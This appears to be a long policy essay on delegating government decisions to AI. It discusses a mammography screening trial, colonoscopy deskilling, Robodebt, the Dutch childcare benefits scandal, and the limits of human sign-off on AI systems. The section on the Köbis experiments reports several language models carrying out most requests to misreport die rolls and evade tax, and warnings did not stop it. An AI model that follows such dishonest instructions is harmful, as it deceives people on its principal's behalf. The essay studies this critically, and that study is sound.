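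Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers per woman screened and raised almost the same number of false alarms. These results did not show whether the AI had caused radiologists to miss dangerous cancers. Missed cancers often cause symptoms before the next screening, so the trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published those results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers that emerged by the end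 of follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the saving in radiologists' time. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the other extra cancers would either have been found later or never have caused harm, and we can't tell from the trial how many were of each kind. Reassuringly, AI screening didn't find more of the least aggressive early tumours. As Sánchez notes, none of the analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

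The AI in the trial also had less authority than the housing system in the example. At least one radiologist read every scan. The AI influenced how much human attention a woman got, but radiologists decided whether to call her back. They called back fewer than 40% of the women whose scans the AI had put in its highest-risk group, roughly the top 1%. An office copying the Swedish design would keep a caseworker on every claim and drop a second check from most.

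Hernström and colleagues write that the time saved would let radiologists do more complex work with patients. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, hoped for something similar and said it might shorten waiting times. The trial counted readings, not hours, and didn't record how radiologists used the time. The readings it removed were second looks at lower-risk scans, which are probably quicker than average, so the saving in hours may be less than 44%. Radiologists could refer difficult scans to a meeting where two of them decided together. The number of these meetings hardly changed, so within the screening itself they didn't spend the extra time discussing more hard cases.

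Mammography also suits AI well because the task is to spot something in an image. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't involve real patients, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that AI does the easy part and leaves the hard part to people, because here the AI was better at the hard part. This is closer to the case in which Ide and Talamàs expect some experts to move down into routine work.

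### Do people lose the skill?

If AI does the routine work, the people who supervise it get less practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effects of this at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

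Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those done afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study can't prove that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors who had never used it. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and included more men, which would raise it, so other differences are likely. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors also seem to have been busier. The study counted 795 examinations in the three months before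 AI was introduced and 1,382, with and without AI, in the three months of data from afterwards. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more even if AI had never been introduced.

Detection of advanced adenomas did not change, so the missed growths were probably the less serious ones. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. A change of habit seems more likely to me than a loss of ability, because a doctor who is used to on-screen prompts may search less actively when the prompts are off. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had such software. A habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients examined on a day without AI are worse off either way.

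Other research suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring sign for colonoscopy with AI. Sánchez considers the Polish finding a signal that needs further testing, which seems right. To check for deskilling, a clinic could keep switching the software off on random days and track what its doctors find without it.

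### Learning on easy cases

The Polish doctors had learned their trade before the software arrived. The worry is greater for people who start work after AI has taken over the routine cases, because they may need practice on those cases to learn to handle the hard ones.

Ide and Talamàs describe the knowledge that problem-solvers need as tacit, meaning people build it up by seeing what works and what fails and can't fully write it down. But their model gives each person a fixed amount of knowledge from the start, so it can show AI moving people into problem-solving without accounting for how the next generation of problem-solvers will learn. If people acquire tacit knowledge by doing routine work, the gains in the model may last only until those already trained retire.

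In the housing office, a new caseworker used to see nine ordinary claims for every hard one. From the ordinary claims she learned what a normal payslip or drop in income looks like, and so what should make her suspicious. Once AI handles those claims, she sees only the exceptions. She may also see less of her senior colleagues. Beane and Anthony, whose research Ide and Talamàs cite, found that junior analysts in investment banks were growing more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had once involved the juniors.

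Some routine work teaches very little, though. A caseworker probably learns more from her first hundred payslips than from the next thousand. Ide and Talamàs also cite a 2022 Litera survey of merger lawyers, according to which AI document review had let junior lawyers spend more time with clients and on legal analysis. Litera sells software to law firms, so the survey calls for some caution, but the result is plausible, and junior lawyers can learn the law in ways other than reading contracts all day.

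An office can also set aside routine claims for practice. If caseworkers kept a random tenth of them, this would take up 22.5 of the 225 hours saved each month. Trainees could decide these claims without seeing the AI's answers, then compare their decisions with the AI's. The office would see the lost hours in every month's figures, but it would see the benefit only years later, when it needs somebody who can decide a claim unaided.

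Michael Schrage of MIT makes a broader version of the argument in a white paper described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. He thinks that whenever people delegate a task, they also choose which kinds of judgment they will keep practising. In one of his examples, a finance chief facing a late night and 17 open decisions tells an AI agent to clear the queue. Some of those decisions may have been the ones she most needed to think about. The argument is theoretical, but it points to a weakness in the supporters' claim, which assumes that people will delegate easy decisions and keep difficult ones. Tired people may instead delegate the difficult ones, because they most want to be rid of those.

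### Are government jobs shifting towards expert work?

If AI were freeing officials to make decisions that need judgment, agencies should employ fewer clerks and more experts. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, looked for this shift in the employment records of US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. They gave each occupation a fixed score for how far AI could in principle affect its tasks, then averaged the scores across each agency's staff.

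When an agency's average score rose by one standard deviation in a quarter, the share of its staff in routine posts (including clerical and manual jobs) fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the share in expert posts (professional and technical jobs) rose by 1.5.

The study has no data on whether any agency used AI, although its results resemble the shift that supporters predict. Each occupation's score is fixed, so an agency's average can rise only if its mix of jobs changes. If the Navy replaced some maintenance workers with engineers, whose work AI can affect more, its average score and expert share would rise and its routine share would fall, even if it used no AI. Pieroni and Rossello Roig acknowledge this and claim no causal effect.

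The result also depends on who counts as an expert. The link is stronger when experts are defined as professionals with at least ten years' service, but it reverses when they are defined as the best-paid quarter of staff. Agencies also differed. The Social Security Administration, whose work most resembles the housing office's, moved away from jobs that AI could affect, then partly returned to them. Because the data end in 2024, they provide little evidence about AI agents that can handle a claim from start to finish.

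A useful study would record how many hours staff spent on hard cases before and after their offices introduced such a system. It would also need to count the new work that AI creates. For example, in a July 2026 study by He and co-authors, 802 software developers produced about twice as many code changes for people to review.

Reviewing someone else's code takes judgment, so in a sense these developers' colleagues got more of the work that AI is meant to free people for. But they may have less time for each decision. Suppose a team used to review 20 changes a week at half an hour each. With 40 changes, it must either double its weekly review time from 10 hours to 20 or cut each review to 15 minutes. If it keeps reviewing as carefully as before, the extra 10 hours will probably come out of the time that AI saved on writing the code.

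## What do leaders lose when they stop deciding case by case?

When leaders and their staff stop deciding individual cases, leaders lose two protections against their own mistakes. They hear less about how a policy affects particular people, and they have fewer staff who could refuse to apply it to someone it plainly doesn't fit. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the scandals critics of delegation usually cite, people inside government saw what was going wrong and told their superiors, so ignorance explains less of the harm than the critics suggest.

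### How Robodebt turned tax records into debts

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned too much to receive them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called it "neither fair nor legal" in an overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

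The department had long compared tax records with the earnings that welfare recipients declared. At first, a mismatch only started an investigation. Each year, compliance officers read the roughly 20,000 files that seemed most likely to involve an overpayment and contacted the recipients. If that didn't explain the difference, they asked the employer for details before deciding whether to raise a debt.

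In 2014 the department's compliance branch was under pressure to review more cases, and its staff proposed a much cheaper process. It would cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers working at the old rate would have needed 43 years to review them. A computer would send each recipient the employer's figure and require her to explain online why it differed from what she had reported. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or confirmed the employer's figure, the system would spread her earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It would then raise a debt for any fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received.

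The designers deliberately removed the human check because the predicted savings depended on removing it. They left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, approved the proposal's development in February 2015. Cabinet approved the proposal a month later, as the largest part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

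### Inventing A$1,000 a fortnight

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Her employer reported the right annual total, and she correctly declared no income while on benefit. But averaging wrongly assigns A$1,000 of income to each fortnight she was on benefit, or A$13,000 altogether. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The system then calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. She owes nothing, but with the 10% penalty that the department routinely added, her bill comes to A$6,435.

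Australian law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so that they got help when they needed it. Averaging a year's income works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it gives the wrong answer for many people whose earnings vary. Social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to be assessed wrongly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

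To disprove a debt, people had to find payslips up to five years old, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and some recipients had moved and never got the letter.

From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. In 2020, the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts.

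Other counts are higher. *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* (Mortgage Business) gives more than 400,000 people, and *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Prime Minister of Australia) refers to more than 500,000 victims. Part of the gap may be people who got no refund because they had never paid the debts the government cancelled. The scheme also failed to save money. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) puts its eventual cost to the government at A$565 million.

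### Who knew that averaging was wrong?

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the robodebt scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) and *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* (Self Employed Australia) describe many of the warnings. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (The Mandarin) adds others, including those from a member of staff and the tax office in 2017.

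| Date | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those worked out by hand | Human Services, from its own analysis | It kept developing the scheme |
| Late 2014 to January 2015 | Averaging might be inconsistent with the law | Senior officials in Social Services, then Human Services | Human Services removed references to averaging from its draft briefing |
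| February 2015 | The scheme would need a change in the law | Morrison and the human services minister, Marise Payne | Morrison approved further work; the proposal that went to Cabinet said no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 | Averaging was producing wrong debts | Alan Tudge, by then human services minister, from a national welfare council | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
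| January 2017 | Staff could not check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied | Tudge, from a whistleblower | The department publicly called the claims incorrect |
| Early 2017 | The method of calculating debts had changed dramatically | Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services, from a member of her staff | Averaging continued |
| July 2017 | Human Services should explain how it used tax data or stop using it | Human Services, from a tax office manager | Averaging continued |
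| August 2018 | Averaging was unlawful, according to an outside law firm's draft advice | Social Services | Nobody asked for a final version |
| September 2019 | Averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government, from the Solicitor-General | The government stopped relying on it two months later |

These warnings often reached people who could have acted on them, but officials also kept information from one another. Throughout 2016, briefings to the minister reported record numbers of reviews and large savings but left out staff concerns and faults in the system. Officials also assured Cabinet that the method of assessing income would not change. In 2017 both departments misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman then concluded that the scheme's rules followed the law, and ministers used that conclusion to dismiss other objections.

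Robodebt therefore left some leaders less informed about the cases, though much of this was because officials edited documents. Other leaders were still well informed. The Royal Commission found that Tudge knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices, including ones based on averaging. More information about cases would have made little difference to a minister in that position.

A tribunal that heard appeals also ruled repeatedly that averaging couldn't prove a debt. Human Services followed the tribunal's orders in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It responded similarly after a number of recipients pursued under the scheme died by suicide. Some deaths may have led to a review of that person's case, but none led to a review of how the department raised debts.

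Responsibility was hard to establish even after the inquiry, which referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. The commission referred nobody for prosecution because courts couldn't use key admissions from its investigation as evidence.

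### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefits and drove many of them into debt. A discriminatory algorithm, which is often blamed for the affair, only influenced whose claims officials examined. A harsh law and the officials who enforced it caused most of the harm that followed.

The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past claims to score claims for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether applicants were Dutch as one sign of risk. It also found that officials had used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud, so both the software and the officials had discriminated. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

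A high score sent the claim to an official, who could in principle find nothing wrong and approve it. But *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reported that officials knew only that the family was under suspicion and got no explanation of why the model had rated the claim as risky.

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. Under the tax authority's interpretation of the law, those who couldn't prove they had paid their full share had to repay the whole allowance, so a missing receipt for €100 might lead to a bill for €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

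*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary inquiry's report from December 2020, blamed several parts of the state. Parliament had passed a law with too little room for hardship, ministers had pressed for a crackdown on fraud, and the courts had let the tax authority's interpretation of the law stand. Fraud teams had also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childcare agency. People made those choices and ignored warnings. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated one such group wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

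The risk model and the recovery rule each made the other more harmful. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 families with the same small gap in their paperwork. If the model sends half of the first group's claims for checks and a tenth of the second's, 500 families in the first group and 100 in the second face ruinous bills for the same mistake. A model that ignored nationality might have spread the harm more evenly, but each family officials caught would still have owed the full allowance. A proportionate rule would have cut each bill to an amount most families could pay, but the first group would still have faced five times as many checks.

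### Fewer mistakes, all in one place

A system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces can still be much worse for some people. Suppose caseworkers decide 100,000 claims a year and get 5% wrong, for unrelated reasons such as tiredness or a misread form. A new system gets 2% wrong, but all 2,000 of its mistakes affect the 4,000 claimants with irregular incomes.

| | Caseworkers | System |
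|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 100,000 claims | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Mistakes among 4,000 people with irregular incomes | about 200 | 2,000 |
| Risk for someone with an irregular income | 5% | 50% |
| Risk for everyone else | 5% | 0% |

With the system, half of the claimants with irregular incomes get a wrong decision, ten times as many as before. A director who looked only at overall accuracy would still buy it. She would also see fewer complaints, since if a tenth of the people wronged complain, complaints fall from 500 to 200.

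Checking a decision twice also helps less when the errors are systematic. If a second caseworker reviews each claim independently and also errs 5% of the time, both will be wrong in only about 250 of the 100,000 claims, but running the same program twice gives the same 2,000 mistakes. Systematic errors also repeat from year to year. With caseworkers, a claimant has a one in 8,000 chance of a wrong decision three years in a row, while someone whose income pattern the system mishandles may get one every year. Robodebt reviewed several years of people's earnings at once, so the same flaw could produce a debt for each year.

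Human officials' errors aren't fully independent either, because officials share training, managers and prejudices. The Dutch officials, for example, awarded some female students less because women could sew. The fraud teams in the childcare affair didn't need software to make a concentrated error. Automation makes this kind of error more consistent and applies it to more people.

An agency that applies a rule consistently can fix all 2,000 mistakes by changing the rule, and it can search its records for everyone affected. But first it has to measure errors separately for the people most likely to suffer them, and treat a successful appeal as possible evidence about everyone in the same position. Human Services did neither for most of the time Robodebt ran.

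### Do people cheat more through a machine?

Delegation may also distance leaders from responsibility by letting them benefit from a dishonest act without thinking of it as their own. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which lying pays. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported each result, earning one US cent for a one, two cents for a two, and so on. An honest player would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60.

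Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a machine to do it, in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule stating what the machine should report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data from which the machine would learn | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

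The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let them choose whether to delegate. About half did, and among them the results were almost the same.

People who cheat by writing a rule have to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, while people who turn the dial towards profit never have to say how the machine should earn it. Köbis and colleagues therefore expected the dial and the example data to make cheating easier. Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected, so using a machine may ease the conscience a little even when the instruction is explicit.

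The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who left it near the middle out of indecision was classed as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they measured the size of the false reports instead of counting honest people.

They then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, for both a human and an AI agent. The participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some dishonesty, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of delegation, because it suggests that people become less honest mainly because they can set a goal without saying how to reach it, which leaders can also do with human staff. *Delegation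 to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar finding by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber from an experiment without machines. People deciding how much to give away tended to pick human agents who would give the least.

The larger difference was in how the agents responded. Another 975 people acted as human agents and earned more if they followed their instructions. When told to cheat fully, about half refused. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of such requests, and that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%. Both kinds of agent behaved much as before when the researchers gave them instructions written for the other kind, so the wording doesn't explain the gap.

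Warnings reduced the models' compliance with dishonest instructions but usually didn't eliminate it. A general reminder about fairness was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the user's own instructions. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded more readily to every type of warning than the newer models did. A director who wants a dishonest result is unlikely to add such a ban herself, so someone else would have to control that part of the instructions.

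Köbis and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a tax-evasion game, in which cheating harmed others. The same team ran these repetitions, and newer systems have since replaced all four models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the AI agents that a ministry might buy now. People who refused to lie for a stranger in the online experiment also risked only a bonus of a few cents, while a civil servant who refuses a minister may risk her career. The share who refuse in a real department might therefore be far below half.

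Delegating to software doesn't always make people behave worse, either. According to the same paper that describes the Hamman experiment, people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In that game, people benefited if everyone cooperated, whereas in the die game the only temptation was to lie.

### Would officials have stopped it?

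One weakness in the critics' use of these scandals is that neither involved a highly autonomous AI. The Dutch model ranked claims for people to examine. Murray and colleagues describe Robodebt's algorithm as simple enough that its harms were entirely predictable. It applied fixed rules, and the Royal Commission called it "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. In both countries, people chose the policy and ignored the warnings.

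Averaging was unlawful whether software or clerks did it. In 2015 Human Services ran a version of the scheme in which staff handled the cases but still relied on averaged tax figures if a recipient didn't respond. After the online system ran into trouble, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, but averaging continued for more than two years because they had to apply the same rule.

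Critics reply that automation removed the officials who would have noticed. In *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026), an opinion article for The Point, Bill Browne writes that humans decided on Robodebt but automated data-matching made it possible. The caseload supports his claim, since the department would have needed nearly nine times its former rate of reviews to get through 866,857 cases by hand in five years. Paying the extra officers would have used up some of the expected savings, and any of them could have objected, worked slowly or spoken to a journalist.

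However, the remaining officials did notice. Staff warned their managers, one wrote to the head of the department and another went to the press. But they could no longer do anything about an individual case. Under the old process, an officer who doubted a figure could ring the employer and decline to raise the debt. Under the new one, according to the whistleblower's account in Self Employed Australia, officers couldn't even check the system's result against payslips that the recipient had already sent in. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officers lost real authority over the debts, and they could only complain to people who wanted the savings.

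Officers' ability to refuse matters more than whether anyone notices a problem, because thousands of debts that officers have declined to raise are harder for a leader to disregard than a complaint. AI agents could weaken an institution more than the crude Robodebt program did, because they can take over work that still needs people today, such as reading payslips and answering letters. An agency that no longer needs those people also loses their ability to refuse.

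The Dutch affair limits how far this argument goes. Officials there still examined the claims and signed the decisions, yet most enforced the all-or-nothing rule. They had been told, and the courts agreed, that the law gave them no choice. Human officials restrain a bad policy only if they have some discretion, enough information to judge a case, and reason to believe using their judgment won't end their careers.

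### Could complete logs bring leaders closer to the cases?

Leaders never had a clear view of cases decided on paper either. A housing director in 1980 might have remembered a few striking files, but finding out how many refused tenants had irregular incomes would have taken clerks weeks in the archive. If an AI system logs every decision and the facts behind it, as the UAE's control tower is meant to do for federal agents, a director today could have the answer in minutes. Supporters of delegation are right that automation can shorten information distance, even for the concentrated errors that are hardest to see from an average.

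The director would need to read the right claims. In the earlier example, the system is wrong in 2% of all claims. If she reads 20 claims at random each month, she won't find any mistakes in two months out of three. If she reads 20 from people with irregular incomes, she should find about ten mistakes. The log makes the second search easy once somebody suspects that irregular income is the problem. An office that doesn't yet suspect a cause could start with decisions overturned on appeal and search for others like them.

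Robodebt's leaders had numbers of this kind. Human Services knew in 2014 that averaged debts almost never matched those calculated by hand. In its pilots, only 40% of recipients got in touch, which suggested that about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The department also hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme but never took delivery of the firm's critical report. A log helps leaders who want to know about such problems, but others can leave it unread, just as they can a report.

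Logging a minister's searches might reduce responsibility distance, because a record of what she searched for and found would make it harder for her to claim ignorance. But a cautious minister may decide not to search if any search might later count as evidence that she knew. A rule requiring senior officials to review certain cases every month would remove that choice.

Logs also contain only what reached the system. Suppose the woman who earned A$26,000 had moved house before the department wrote to her. The log would record that she received a letter, failed to reply and owed A$6,435. Every entry would look normal, and an AI system summarising thousands of such entries for the director would probably report that many recipients were failing to cooperate. An officer who rang her would have learned within minutes that she never got the letter.

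The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended several ways to get such facts to senior officials. Front-line staff should have better channels for telling managers what they see, the agency should bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and those officials should spend some time serving the public themselves. An agency that uses AI for most of its cases could still do all of this, provided it keeps enough front-line work for senior officials to take part in. A director who spent one morning a month phoning people who hadn't answered their letters would soon find out how many had moved.

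## Can review, appeal and audit keep someone answerable?

Governments that delegate decisions to AI systems usually try to keep someone answerable by requiring human sign-off. This is a weaker check than it seems, because reviewers often lack the time, evidence or freedom to disagree. Random audits are better at exposing faults in the system, and appeals can correct individual cases. But none of these methods achieves much unless the person who answers for the system can also change it or switch it off.

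### The case against human sign-off

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of these approaches has much evidence behind it. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by paying a clerk to approve each one. Officials with real discretion often follow the system when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Police in London, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. The policies that call for meaningful involvement don't define the term, so an agency can't tell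 whether it has complied.

Sign-off can also make a bad system easier to adopt. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to score reports of child neglect, and its officials defended the algorithm partly on the grounds that staff could disregard the score. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on similar grounds. If staff rarely catch errors, their freedom to disagree helps justify the system without making it safer.

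Experiments since then mostly support this pessimism. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men. The researchers warned participants using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's.

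The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overruled it to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

People who show no bias on their own can adopt an AI system's bias. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a study in which people chose job candidates of different races at equal rates when they worked alone, but chose the candidates that a biased AI recommended up to 90% of the time when they saw its advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions that the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, where a reviewer is most needed, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

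*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this research uses artificial tasks. A caseworker with a real tenant in front of her might take more care than someone choosing between two short profiles online, or less if she has a long queue and a manager who counts how many claims she closes.

### Where reviewers do help

Reviewers sometimes correct a system's mistakes. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared shortlists of job candidates on a measure of gender fairness where a higher score is fairer. The AI's own shortlists scored at most 0.699, and recruiters who reviewed them raised the score to 0.791. That was slightly below the 0.813 recruiters achieved when they searched without the AI. Green also cites an evaluation of the Allegheny tool that found staff had overruled many of its erroneous scores.

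Human review can fail even without AI. When someone sues over a debt and the debtor doesn't respond, an American court may grant a default judgment for the full amount, but its staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen requirements, using around 55 pages of documents. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students rechecked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% should have failed outright, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The court receives as many as 30,000 such requests a year, so a 4% error rate means up to 1,200 people a year losing a case that the court should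 have thrown out.

The researchers then built an assistant that checks each requirement and links its answer to a passage or table in the case file. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were on average 6% more accurate and 26% faster per requirement. The students had more time than court staff do, and the researchers were testing their own tool, so a trial inside the court would be more convincing. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can review an AI's work quickly and well when they can check its answers against the original documents.

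Explaining how the AI reached its answer may be less useful. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display people use to check the work of a web-browsing AI agent. With the new display, their 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the paper's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

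Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. But the contrast with Los Angeles makes sense, because a list of steps can look sensible even when one of them is wrong, while a caseworker can check whether a quoted payslip shows the income the system used. A housing office should therefore show its caseworkers the line on the payslip before a paragraph of reasoning.

### What a recommendation does to the person who signs

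Reviewers also think about what will happen to them if they are wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates this motive from the information an algorithm provides. Bail judges in Kentucky already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation, based on the same prediction, that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Because the recommendation added no new information about risk, it should not have changed judges' decisions if they cared only about information.

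Instead, lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50%. Some of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the predictions, because the new policy also required them to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges were already using the predictions in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, she attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

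Her explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this explanation, but they don't show what judges were thinking, and some may have read the recommendation as a sign that the state wanted more leniency. Advice doesn't always have such an effect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI advice to judges, reports that the first randomised trial of a bail algorithm found no effect, although judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time.

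Suppose a caseworker gets ten times as much blame for a mistake made by overruling the system as for one made by following it. To minimise her expected blame, she should overrule it only when she is more than 91% sure it is wrong. If a wrong award and a wrong refusal do equal harm, she would minimise expected harm by overruling it whenever she is more than 50% sure. When she is between 50% and 91% sure the system is wrong, minimising blame therefore means signing a decision she believes is probably wrong.

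Closer public scrutiny of the person who signs off on a decision may strengthen the incentive to follow an algorithm's recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' rate of misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often brought little public benefit.

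### The nearest person takes the blame

People who follow an algorithm don't always escape blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which people blamed a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator became a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

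One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, but the design of the control room had made the operators' serious mistake likely, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the pipes.

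Elish also discusses a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her phone had been streaming a television programme, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert while the car drove itself, and had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own software was in control.

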